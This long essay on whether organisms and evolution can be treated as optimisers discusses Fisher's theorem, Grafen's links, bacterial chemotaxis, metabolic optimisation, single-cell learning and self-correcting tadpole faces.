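This example depends on animals affecting one another's fitness, but average fitness can also fall when they don't. Birch cites a 1964 model in which two genes interact. Particular versions of the two genes may work well together and badly apart, and sexual reproduction keeps separating them, so successful parents can have unsuccessful offspring. Average fitness rises reliably in simple models of a single gene, with random mating and fixed differences in survival, but it may not once we relax those assumptions.

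In 1930 the geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection can never reduce fitness. For decades many biologists regarded it as at best approximately true.

On the modern reading, which George Price worked out in 1972, Fisher's fundamental theorem is exact but covers only part of the change in average fitness. It gives the part caused by changes in gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect on fitness held constant. A population that is half cooperators and half defectors illustrates this.

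- Cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the population averages 2.25. In the next generation, two thirds are defectors.
- If each type still had the same number of offspring as before, the new average would be 2.5. This rise of 0.25 is the part the theorem describes. It equals the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the average, 2.25.
- But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors about 2.33. The true average is 1.89.

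Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, say that Fisher's theorem shows at most that selection tends to raise average fitness, and that this tendency may not be realised. Birch doubts that the theorem shows even a biologically meaningful tendency. The example supports Birch. Selection removed the cooperators, which made the surroundings worse, so it would be odd to attribute the gain of 0.25 to selection but the loss of 0.61 to the surroundings.

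### Grafen's link between selection and optimisation

Average fitness is a poor guide to what selection maximises, so the biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify the method through individuals instead. His 2002 paper, *A first formal link between the price equation and an optimization program*, connects two pieces of mathematics. In the Price equation, the change in a gene's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the gene and relative fitness. In the half-and-half population, the covariance between being a defector and relative fitness is 1/6, and the share of defectors rises by that amount, from 1/2 to 2/3. An optimisation program is a set of options and a quantity to maximise.

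Grafen proves several conditional statements that connect changes in gene frequency with optimisation by individuals. For example, if every individual has the best available option, selection has nothing to change. If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with individuals' success. Grafen presents these links as a secure foundation for saying that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, he says the project bridges the gap between biologists who assume this and those who deny that selection optimises any useful measure of fitness.

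Okasha and Paternotte object that Grafen's links are true even in populations where organisms are far from optimal. Sickle-cell anaemia is the usual example. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, because they resist malaria without having the disease. But when two of them have children, on average only half inherit one copy. A quarter inherit none and are vulnerable to malaria, and a quarter inherit two and have the disease. Selection therefore keeps the population at a balance in which many people don't have the best available genotype, and all of Grafen's links are still true.

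Ecologists need a stronger claim, that selection usually produces the best option and that the options are reasonably varied. Grafen calls cases like sickle-cell anaemia exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte reply that interactions between genes are common. If the success of ecologists' predictions shows that these interactions seldom matter, then that success justifies the method, and the proofs add no further support.

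Fitness maximisation may be more plausible over longer periods. Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that genetic details hold at temporary stops before it reaches a final one. For instance, a mutation that put both versions of the malaria gene on one chromosome might let parents pass on the best combination every time. Mathematical work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman also suggests that long-term evolution tends towards local optima. But a population can spend a very long time at a temporary stop. Birch suggests looking for principles that hold only under certain conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. This takes more work than a general proof, but it is the only approach here from which we could learn anything about a given fly.

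### When an organism's traits pull in different directions

According to Okasha, when we attribute a goal to an organism, we claim more than that each of its traits has a function. We also commit ourselves to what he calls unity of purpose, which requires that all the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own fitness. If they did, treating the organism as an agent picks out a real pattern that a list of functions would leave out.

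The condition fails when a gene spreads by promoting its own transmission at the organism's expense. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying their Y chromosome. These males have far fewer working sperm, all of which carry the variant.

Suppose a normal male would father 100 offspring, 50 of which would inherit his X chromosome. A male with the variant might father only 70, but all 70 would inherit it. He would have 30 fewer offspring, while the chromosome would gain 20 copies. In this simple calculation, the variant gains as long as he fathers more than half the normal number. His courtship serves his own reproduction but his sperm production works against it, so it is a mistake to ask what he is trying to achieve by destroying half his sperm.

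Parasites can have a similar effect. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke forages like any other ant by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that don't carry it. Biologists could explain how such a gene spread, but they couldn't appeal to what the mother wants, as they do when rats kill malformed pups, because she is destroying healthy offspring.

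Such conflicts are fairly common, but most organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. For example, the usual shuffling of chromosomes gives each gene the same chance of getting into a sperm or egg, and many animals kill cells that behave abnormally. Biologists can therefore check whether an organism has unity of purpose, and it usually does, well enough. But unity of purpose doesn't guarantee that an organism is optimal. A person without the sickle-cell gene may have no internal conflict of this kind and still be vulnerable to malaria.

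### Carrying out adaptations

An organism can behave exactly as a fitness-maximising agent would without aiming at fitness. In the early 1990s the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness as such. Selection favoured particular appetites, fears and rules of behaviour because they led to more offspring in past conditions. Organisms act on them whether or not they still have that effect.

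Male dung flies seem to work like this. A later version of the model predicts that a male should stay for about 42 minutes with a female that has already mated but only about 11 with a virgin, because his share of a virgin's eggs rises much faster. Males stay for about the same time with both. Only about 3 per cent of the females that arrive at a cowpat are virgins, so using a single rule reduces the males' fitness very little. But this case isn't conclusive, since the males may be unable to tell virgins from other females, and an agent that cared only about fitness would then have to use one rule too.

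People are a clearer case because they know how reproduction works. A man who wanted above all to maximise his fitness would be desperate to donate to sperm banks, where he could father many children without raising them. Few men try to do this, and many more take steps to avoid having children when they have sex. This behaviour is much easier to explain if selection gave men a desire for sex and an attachment to children they know than if it gave them the goal of leaving descendants.

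Parker's model is about why one mating time spread and others didn't, and it would be just as good if the fly stopped because of a timer in its nervous system. So we can't infer an animal's goal from an optimality model.

### Does evolution itself have a goal?

On the usual Darwinian view, as Okasha describes it, organisms can behave in goal-directed ways, but the evolutionary process that produced them has no goal. Selection favours traits that lead to more offspring in present conditions, regardless of the long-term effects. It can steadily reduce a population's average fitness, as the spread of the defectors shows, so raising average fitness is a poor candidate for evolution's goal.

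In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) argues that most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed would count as goal-directed to some degree. He uses the field theory he developed with Babcock, treating an evolving lineage as the entity and its ecology as the larger structure that guides it. He doesn't suggest that anything intends the outcome or that it is inevitable.

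McShea's example is the white-throated rail. Rails from Madagascar colonised the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators, and lost the ability to fly. The sea later rose over the island and the flightless birds died out. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar recolonised it and lost the ability to fly a second time. McShea regards the repetition as plasticity, because the lineage took the same path from two starting points. He also finds persistence, because random variation must often have threatened to take the birds off that path.

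Trends that arise by chance or from mathematics alone don't qualify as goal-directed. For example, an animal can't have fewer than zero limbs, so a group that starts with none can only stay the same or gain some, and no field is involved. But suppose a group of birds starts near the smallest size at which a bird can survive. As new species form, some will be larger and none can be much smaller, so their average size rises. McShea counts this trend as goal-directed because the lower limit is physical.

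This is hard to accept, because away from the limit a species is as likely to shrink as to grow, and nothing returns it to a path towards large size if it shrinks. The average size rises because species spread out from a barrier, and the average number of limbs might rise in the same way. If one of these trends has a goal and the other doesn't, only the kind of barrier distinguishes them, and persistence and plasticity no longer play any part in the account.

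The rails are a better case, though two colonisations are not many. Selection took the lineage to the same outcome twice, and would probably do so again. Under field theory, even a marble in a bowl is minimally goal-directed, and anyone who accepts that has little reason to exclude the rails. But the evolving lineage doesn't meet a stricter standard for having a goal. A rail that ran from a predator would be responding to a danger to itself, whereas the lineage could not detect that the loss of flight would be fatal when the sea rose. McShea and the biologists who deny that evolution has a goal agree about all of this, but disagree about how little a process has to do to count as having one.

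## Are single cells optimisers?

A swimming bacterium, unlike an evolving lineage, responds within seconds to what happens to it. *E. coli* is a good test of how little machinery an optimiser needs, because it has no nervous system and biologists know its steering system in great detail.

### How *E. coli* steers

*E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, at roughly 20 micrometres a second. Between runs it tumbles, which points it in a new, largely random direction. It senses a chemical gradient by comparing concentrations over time (Endres, 2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*), as it is too small to compare them at its two ends before random collisions turn it round. It tends to swim for longer before tumbling if the concentration of an attractant is rising, so it drifts up the gradient without picking a direction. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

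Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, set out the chain of proteins responsible.

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind the attractant. Each forms a complex with a kinase called CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins.
2. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then binds to the motors that drive the cell and makes it tumble.
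3. Attractant makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less. This takes a fraction of a second.
4. Another enzyme, CheR, slowly adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, while an enzyme called CheB removes them. Over seconds or minutes, these two bring the kinase back to its resting activity, even though the attractant is still there.

This return to the resting level is called sensory adaptation, and is distinct from adaptation by natural selection. Without it, the kinase of a cell that had swum into a rich patch would stay almost inactive, and the cell could not detect that the next patch was even richer.

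### Integral control of the kinase

Earlier models explained the return to the resting level by giving the reaction rates values that happened to balance. Barkai and Leibler needed only two main assumptions, that CheR works at a constant rate and that CheB acts only on active receptors. In their simplest version, a receptor must carry methyl groups to be active at all. If *M* is the number of receptors with methyl groups and *A* is the number that are active, then

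rate of change of *M* = *r* − *b* × *A* / (*K* + *A*),

where *r* is CheR's constant rate, *b* is CheB's top rate and *K* is the number of active receptors at which CheB works at half that rate. *M* stops changing only when

*A* = *K* × *r* / (*b* − *r*).

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula, so the resting activity is the same whatever the concentration.

Suppose *r* is 1, *b* is 3 and *K* is 10, which makes the resting activity 5. If half the receptors with methyl groups are active, there are 10 receptors with methyl groups. Adding enough attractant to reduce the active share to a quarter lowers activity at once to 2.5. CheB slows to a rate of 0.6 while CheR continues at 1, so receptors with methyl groups accumulate. Once there are 20 of them, activity is back at 5.

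The methyl groups therefore store a running total of how far activity has been from its resting value, just as the integral heater's output depended on the running total of the room's error. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified this mechanism as integral control in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, and argued that any system that adapts this exactly and robustly must contain some form of it.

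When Barkai and Leibler randomly doubled or halved all the rates and protein amounts in their full model, more than 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues changed the amounts of the proteins in living cells and found that adaptation stayed precise, although the time it took and the resting behaviour both varied a good deal. So the mechanism reliably returns a cell to its set point, but the set point itself depends on how much of each enzyme the cell has.

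This set point is a level of kinase activity, not of food, and the cell does not swim in order to restore it. If researchers stick a cell to a glass slide and change the concentration around it, its kinase still returns to its resting activity. The cell needs this correction to be slow in order to climb a gradient. If the methyl groups changed as fast as the kinase responds, they would cancel each change in kinase activity before it could affect the tumbling. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the arrangement as a differentiator, a device whose output follows how fast its input is changing, combined with a filter that smooths out rapid noise.

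*E. coli* regulates its kinase activity around a constant level, or set point. Its drift up the gradient comes from a different loop, the one between the cell's swimming and the concentrations it senses, which has no set point. Treating the set point as the cell's goal therefore correctly identifies what the cell regulates but doesn't explain where it goes.

The cell therefore counts as an optimiser of attractant concentration. It also searches in a minimal sense, since it tries directions at random and keeps going longer in those where the concentration rises. But it can vary only the timing of its tumbles, and its memory lasts only seconds.

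### Attractants that are not food

As in Lee and McShea's channel, a cell can climb a gradient of a chemical that doesn't nourish it. Researchers often use gradients of alpha-methyl-aspartate (MeAsp), which binds to the same receptor as the amino acid aspartate. *E. coli* cannot metabolise MeAsp, so the cells don't use up the gradient during the experiment.

Nothing in the pathway from the aspartate receptor to the motors registers whether a molecule has done the cell any good, so it isn't reasonable to say that a bacterium swimming towards a useless molecule wants food and has made a mistake. A rat that wants food eventually stops visiting a dispenser that delivers plastic pellets, but nothing in this pathway would make a bacterium stop in the same way. Oxygen is a partial exception, because one of the receptors involved responds to the cell's own energy metabolism and so comes closer to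 tracking a benefit.

Other attractants fit the food hypothesis only loosely. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* reports that *E. coli* approaches aspartate, serine, ribose and maltose, but avoids metal ions and leucine, which is an amino acid like aspartate and serine. The paper also reproduces a comparison from a 2022 review by Keegstra and colleagues, in which how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is only weakly related to how much it helps them grow. Chemotaxis seems to have other benefits too, such as taking cells into unoccupied territory.

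We can therefore predict a cell's behaviour better from a list of the chemicals that attract or repel it than from the description "seeks food". Finding food may be the behaviour's function, but it poorly describes what the cell itself is tracking.

### How much information a cell gathers

A cell whose runs last longer uphill must have some information about which way is up. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out how fast a run-and-tumble swimmer can climb with a given amount of it. They measured information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. As a share of its swimming speed, the cell's drift up the gradient can be at most

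*F* × √(0.69 × *I* / (12 × *D*)),

where *I* is the number of bits reaching the motors each second, *D* measures how quickly random collisions turn the cell, and *F* depends on how the cell runs and tumbles. For a typical cell *F* is 0.53. Because of the square root, a little information goes a long way. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of swimming speed.

To find out how much information cells get, Mattingly and colleagues stuck them to glass, raised and lowered the concentration of MeAsp by 10 per cent, ten times each, and used fluorescent proteins to follow each cell's kinase activity. They also measured how much the activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant. Separately, they tracked free-swimming cells in gradients.

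| Distance over which the concentration rises about 2.7-fold | Information reaching the kinases (bits per second) | Drift up the gradient (micrometres per second) | Share of swimming speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.002 | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| 5 mm | 0.009 | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| 2.5 mm | 0.035 | 1.72 | 7.6% |

These small biases are of the same order as the persistence of 0.04 that Lee and McShea measured. A cell would need about one bit of information a second to determine before each tumble whether it was moving up or down the gradient. Even in the steepest of these gradients, it takes nearly half a minute to collect one bit. Yet the cells make good use of the little information in their kinases, climbing at about 66 per cent of the highest speed it allows.

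In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense about as well as physics allows, given that molecules reach the cell at random. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues tested this in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025) by comparing real cells with an ideal cell that registers every arriving molecule, using aspartate at three background concentrations. In shallow gradients, the real cells' kinases captured at most about 1 per cent of the available information. In the steepest gradient considered, they captured about 10 per cent, mainly because the ideal cell had little more information to gain. Noise inside the cell was much larger than the noise from arriving molecules.

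Mattingly and colleagues point out that small biases accumulate over many runs, so a cell need not judge the direction of the gradient correctly on each one, as Berg and Purcell had assumed it must. In their simulations, cells still climbed the gradient when the signal was far too weak to meet Berg and Purcell's condition. They also dispute an estimate that put the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of six of the physical limit. The estimate was based on an assumed averaging time of 0.1 seconds, but an ideal cell could average over about 0.45 seconds. Since the limit depends on the cube of this time, *Vibrio* is about 90 times further from it than estimated.

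The results from 2021 and 2025 are compatible, because a cell can use information well even if it collects it poorly. Climbing speed scales with the square root of information, so a cell with a hundredth of an ideal cell's information should climb at roughly a tenth of its speed.

Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues against reading this as poor performance. In his minimal model, all directions are equally likely after a tumble, and noise makes some runs too short and others too long. In a shallow gradient these errors cancel, so the average drift depends on how steep the gradient is, not on the noise. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, by contrast, are large enough to compare concentrations across their bodies. They head in the direction they estimate, so noise sends them the wrong way.

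This explains well how *E. coli* manages with such a noisy kinase, but it doesn't show that the noise is harmless. The cancellation holds for a cell that responds to the gradient with a given strength. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly to the same gradient without amplifying as much noise, which is presumably why the ideal cells in Mattingly and colleagues' simulations climbed faster. The researchers suggest several reasons why selection might have left the kinase so noisy. The system has to work over a huge range of concentrations and use the same receptor arrays for many chemicals, and better sensing may use more energy than the benefit justifies. Nobody yet knows which of these constraints matter, so the claim that chemotaxis is optimal given its constraints is hard to test.

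### Growth rate as the thing maximised

Metabolism is a better place to look for a quantity that cells maximise, because biologists can calculate the best possible result in advance. They list the chemical reactions a cell can carry out, assume that the cell makes each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it, set a limit on how quickly it can take in food and oxygen, and then find the pattern of reactions that yields the most new cell material.

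In 2002 Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson used this method on *E. coli* growing on glycerol. At first the bacteria grew much more slowly than the model predicted they could. The researchers kept them growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, by repeatedly moving a sample into fresh medium. The growth rate rose from about 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, cutting the doubling time from about three hours to an hour and a quarter. The rise stopped at the optimum that the model had predicted from measured rates of uptake.

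Erez Dekel and Uri Alon studied a single set of proteins in 2005. *E. coli* needs its Lac proteins to use the sugar lactose, but making them takes resources. By measuring growth with and without lactose, Dekel and Alon found that producing the normal full amount slows growth by about 4.5 per cent if there is no lactose to use. With *Z* as the amount of protein relative to that normal amount, and *L* as the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre, the net gain in growth is approximately

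0.17 × *Z* × *L* / (*L* + 0.4) − 0.02 × *Z* / (1 − *Z*/1.8).

The first term is the benefit, which levels off as lactose becomes plentiful. The second is the cost, which climbs steeply as the cell makes more protein. The gain is largest when

*Z* = 1.8 × (1 − √[0.02 × (*L* + 0.4) / (0.17 × *L*)]).

| Lactose (millimoles per litre) | Best amount of Lac protein, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | None |
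| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.16 |

Dekel and Alon then let populations evolve at different lactose concentrations. Within a few hundred generations, the amounts of protein reached about the predicted values. Populations without lactose stopped making the proteins, while those with plenty made slightly more than their ancestors.

These predictions are impressive, but the population did the optimising. Dekel and Alon had added a chemical that kept the Lac genes switched on, so a cell could not adjust production by its usual means. The amount of Lac protein changed because mutants that made a better amount outgrew the rest. In 2006 Christopher Herring and colleagues sequenced bacteria that had evolved on glycerol and found 13 new mutations in five strains. When they put combinations of these mutations into the ancestral strain, it grew as fast as the evolved bacteria. The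 original cells had grown well below their optimum and did not reach it by adjusting within their own lifetimes.

Selection on the populations was also unusually simple. If an experimenter keeps transferring part of a culture to fresh medium, the descendants of the fastest growers take over. In a gut or a pond, selection also favours other traits, such as the ability to survive starvation. One cell's growth in the cultures did little to harm another's, so average growth could rise, unlike the average number of offspring in the population of cooperators and defectors.

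Robert Schuetz and colleagues found signs of such competing demands in 2012. They used carbon isotopes to measure the flow through the main metabolic pathways of nine kinds of bacteria, and compared it with three objectives: making the most cell material from the food, making the most ATP (the molecule that carries energy around the cell), and keeping the total flow through the reactions small. No single objective explained the measurements well, but the bacteria were close to the limit where a cell can do better on one objective only by doing worse on another. Schuetz and colleagues suggested that the bacteria fell short of this limit partly because a cell whose metabolism is ideal for one food has to change more when the food changes.

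A surface like this is weaker evidence than Ibarra and colleagues' prediction, because it covers many outcomes and researchers have some freedom in choosing the objectives. Still, it suggests that maximising growth is a special case that holds when little else matters. *Optimality Principles in the Regulation of Metabolic Networks* goes further, arguing that organisms adjust to maintain their biological functions in a changing environment, and that the adjustments are not objectives in themselves.

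### Cells facing a problem that evolution never posed

A cell adjusts a great deal within its own lifetime. An ordinary *E. coli*, for example, switches on its *lac* genes when it meets lactose, but this is an inherited response to a familiar situation. A cell would have a much stronger claim to be an optimiser in its own right if it could solve a problem none of its ancestors had met.

In 2007 Shay Stern and colleagues reported an experiment that gave yeast an artificial problem, one its ancestors could not have faced. They put a gene that yeast needs to make the amino acid histidine under the control of the system for digesting galactose, which glucose shuts down. They then switched the cells from galactose to glucose without supplying histidine, so the cells needed a gene that their own regulation was turning off. The population still adapted within about ten generations. More than 1,200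 genes changed their activity, and many of the changes differed when the researchers repeated the experiment. An evolved response should look much the same each time, so this suggests that the cells found different solutions.

A rival explanation is that a few mutants took over. If mutants double ten times while the other cells don't divide, they become about a thousand times more common relative to the rest. To take over that quickly, they would have to make up at least about one cell in a thousand near the start, far more than we would expect for most mutations. In 2010 Lior David and colleagues, working with the same kind of rewired yeast, found that no cells were adapted before the switch to glucose but a large fraction adapted after it, which counts against the rare-mutant explanation. But in 2013 they also found mutations in parts of the galactose system in some adapted cells but not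 others, so genetic change contributed in at least some cases.

In 2018, Peter Freddolino and colleagues proposed how a cell might carry out this kind of search. The activity of each gene fluctuates at random. If the cell's overall health improves after a change, the cell reinforces that change, and otherwise the fluctuations continue. This is the run-and-tumble strategy applied to genes, with health in place of attractant. Their evidence came from yeast. They put a gene the cells needed under the control of artificial DNA sequences that had no evolved connection with the challenge. The cells still raised the gene's activity, and interfering with the enzymes that modify the packaging of DNA changed how well they did so. That fits the idea that the packaging stores a record of recent changes. It is much less clear how a signal about the health of the whole cell would act on the right gene.

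A cell may not even need such a record. In 2006 Akiko Kashiwagi and colleagues gave *E. coli* an artificial switch with two stable states, each suited to a different nutrient shortage, but no sensor to detect which shortage it faced. The cells usually ended up in the right state. Kashiwagi's team proposed that random fluctuations are relatively larger in a cell that is doing badly, so it is more likely to leave the wrong state than the right one.

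These experiments are the best evidence that a single cell can optimise something closer to its own welfare than the concentration of a chemical is. If Freddolino and colleagues are right, the cell ranks states by how well it is doing and can find one that none of its ancestors was in. Its ability to search would still be a product of evolution, but the particular state it found would not.

### Stentor's sequence of responses

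*Stentor roeselii* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that lives in ponds, often attached to a surface. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Jennings described how it responded when he released a stream of irritating particles onto it. It first bent away. If the particles kept coming, it reversed the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, which pushed the particles away. If that failed, it contracted into its tube, and after several contractions it let go and swam away.

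A 1967 attempt to repeat this failed, and many biologists lost interest. But the researchers had used a different species of *Stentor*, which is more inclined to swim than to stay attached. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena went back to *Stentor roeselii*, using plastic beads as the irritant. Cells varied a good deal, and some skipped steps, but across all the recordings the milder responses tended to come before the drastic ones. Once a cell had contracted, the choice between contracting again and detaching looked like the toss of a fair coin.

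This makes *Stentor* a simple searching system, since it tries something else when a response fails and stays where it is when one succeeds. No one has shown that it works out which action suits the situation, and the rough order of the list seems to be inherited. The coin toss is also evidence against the idea that the cell counts failed contractions and leaves after enough of them.

### Disputed learning in single cells

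If a cell could learn which action works, its list would no longer be fixed. Habituation, the simplest kind of learning, is fairly well established in single cells. *Stentor coeruleus* contracts when someone taps its dish, but after many taps it contracts less often. Habituation saves a cell from wasting effort on a harmless disturbance, but it only weakens an existing response.

Associative learning, in which an organism comes to treat one thing as a sign of another, would matter much more. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire coated with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, which eat bacteria. Later the cells gathered around a clean wire, and she concluded that they had learned to associate the wire with food. Donald Jensen objected that bacteria from the coated wire had stayed in the water, so the cells might have been gathering around food. In a 2021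 review, Samuel Gershman and colleagues argued that biologists had dismissed Gelber's work too quickly, since she had answered some of the criticisms with further experiments.

In 2019, Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues placed amoebae in an electric field, which normally makes most of them crawl towards the negative electrode, while an attractive peptide came from the positive side. Many later crawled towards the positive electrode when the field was on and the peptide was absent. This looks like associative learning, though it would be more convincing if several independent laboratories had found the same thing. There is no good reason to rule out associative learning in a cell, since chemical changes can store a record of past events, as *E. coli*'s methyl groups do for a few seconds. But the evidence is too limited to support general claims about what single cells can learn.

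### Automata or agents?

In a 2017 paper on bacterial cognition, Fulda argues that bacteria are agents even though they do not think. He calls them agents because they respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that their surroundings present to an organism with their needs and abilities. In his view, they adjust too well to their circumstances to be mere machines but lack the open-ended flexibility of a thinking animal. He thinks that treating them as automata and crediting them with thought both rest on the mistaken assumption that an agent must be able to think.

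*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that goal-directed behaviour isn't enough for agency. If natural selection has already fixed how a bacterium responds to each combination of inputs, its behaviour should be credited to selection rather than to the bacterium, just as where a robot lawnmower mows should be credited to its designer. On this view, an organism acts for itself only when its evolved goals conflict and selection has not fixed which should win, as when a lion approaches a gazelle that is feeding. *E. coli* sometimes pauses when it receives conflicting signals, and the paper suggests that this might count as agency if what the cell does next could be explained only by its particular circumstances.

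This test would be hard to apply. The paper excludes choices that are merely random, and Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli*'s kinase fluctuates a great deal even when nothing outside the cell changes. We would therefore expect unpredictable outcomes after a pause even if the cell weighed no goals. The argument about credit also conflates where a rule came from with whether the system using it is optimising now. A programmer may write every line of a chess program, but the program still searches for a move during a game.

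For chemotaxis, though, the automaton view is stronger than Fulda's. A bacterium can't feed on MeAsp, so explaining its climb as a response to an opportunity to feed means treating the climb as an error. A description of the receptors and methyl groups predicts the climb, and also that the cell will stop responding if the concentration stays constant. Mentioning the affordance adds nothing to the prediction, although Fulda could rightly reply that organisms often make mistakes about affordances.

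His middle position fits the rewired yeast much better. Nobody could have predicted from the yeast's evolved responses to glucose which genes would change. The changes differed from one experiment to the next, but the cells repeatedly started growing again. Predicting that the cells would find some way to make histidine therefore worked better than using any available list of inherited responses, and it doesn't require a yeast cell to think.

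## Do tissues and embryos pursue a target shape?

Each rewired yeast cell had to keep only itself alive. In an embryo, thousands or millions of cells have to build one body, although each touches only its neighbours. Embryos often manage this even after serious damage. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the cells of very early sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could develop into a complete but smaller larva. He came to think that only a vital force could explain this.

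The biologist Michael Levin thinks that explaining how tissues and embryos reach their shape requires goals but not a vital force. In his view, a group of cells can steer towards an anatomical set point, or target shape, much as a thermostat brings a room to a set temperature.

### Levin's terms

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, take their definition of intelligence from William James: a system is intelligent to the extent that it can reach the same goal in more than one way. They define an agent as any system that can promote its goals, and a "significant" agent as one that measures something, compares it with a set point and acts to reduce the difference. Agents need not be conscious or alive. They count a thermostat as an agent but not a piece of granite, because the granite has neither persistence nor plasticity. They say that a system has a goal whenever treating it as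 having one helps us predict and control it well. This is close to Dennett's view but puts more weight on control.

Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the scale in space and time of the goals they can pursue. It covers the region in which a departure from the goal can set off a correction. *E. coli* compares concentrations over a few seconds, so its light cone is tiny. A salamander that regrows the missing part of a leg, and then stops, would have one that is centimetres across and weeks long. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin proposes that evolution led from simple homeostasis to such large-scale goals. But a large result doesn't always come from a large goal. A glacier can carve a valley many kilometres long without correcting anything, so we have to find the correction before we can measure the light cone.

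Newts provide the clearest case of reaching the same end by different means. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have larger cells, but their kidney tubules are the usual size because each contains fewer cells. According to *Bioelectric networks*, a review by Levin, when the cells are huge, a single cell bends round to form the tube. This rules out a mechanism that always joins the same number of cells, since larger cells would then produce a bigger tubule. Cells might instead keep joining until the tube reaches a certain width. That rule is simple, but following it requires some way of registering the width, which would be a form of feedback.

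### Tadpoles whose faces correct themselves

Experiments on tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* come closest to Powers's test for a controlled variable. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) produced tadpoles with badly formed faces by disabling a pump that moves hydrogen ions out of cells. They reported in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* that these faces can become more normal as the tadpoles grow. According to Levin's review, displaced facial organs take new paths, and travel different distances, to reach the normal arrangement.

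In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues looked for the same effect after four other treatments: three drugs (thioridazine, ethanol and ICI 118,551) and a molecule that interferes with cartilage formation. They stained the cartilage of 15 to 33 tadpoles per group at each stage and scored how badly formed it was.

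| Treatment | Cartilage defects counted | When feeding begins | Later, but before metamorphosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severe | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| Cartilage inhibitor | Any | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe | At least 90% | At least 90% |

Among untreated tadpoles, at most 10 per cent had moderate or severe defects at any stage. Pinet and colleagues also measured the positions of facial features. In tadpoles treated with thioridazine, the average angle between the nostrils and the midline differed from normal by more than 10 degrees at first and by less than 3 degrees later. The angle at the corners of the mouth became indistinguishable from normal. The researchers also followed some individual tadpoles and saw their faces improve, so the deaths of the worst cases can't fully explain the improvement.

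The results count strongly against a fixed schedule of movements. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a displaced nostril would stay displaced by the same amount. Growth would reduce the error as an angle, since the same gap spans a smaller angle on a larger head, but the head would have to become more than three times as long to reduce an error of 10 degrees to 3. The cartilage also changed shape, which simple enlargement wouldn't explain.

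Tadpoles normally remodel their faces when they turn into frogs, so Pinet and colleagues checked whether the treated ones had started this remodelling early. Metamorphosis depends on thyroid hormone, but a drug that blocks its production did not prevent the correction. A drug that mimics dopamine did prevent the nostrils from returning to their normal angle, and it also shifted the nostrils of healthy tadpoles. This suggests that the process that repairs a face also keeps a normal one in shape, as we would expect of feedback. But the same drug did not stop misshapen eyes from improving, so different processes may correct different features.

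The correction also has limits. Tadpoles treated with ICI 118,551 often lacked pieces of cartilage and never grew them. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but can't make missing parts. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) describes a defect that doesn't fit this explanation. Tadpoles exposed to the drug ivermectin had all the main pieces of the jaw, but the jaw was too narrow and became narrower with age. Their eyes had a normal shape at first but later became abnormal.

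Levin could reply that ivermectin damages whatever corrects the face without changing the target shape, just as a broken boiler leaves a room cold without changing the thermostat's setting. This is plausible, since Jones and colleagues found that the nerves also developed differently in these tadpoles. But without independent evidence of the damage, the same reply could explain away any face that failed to improve.

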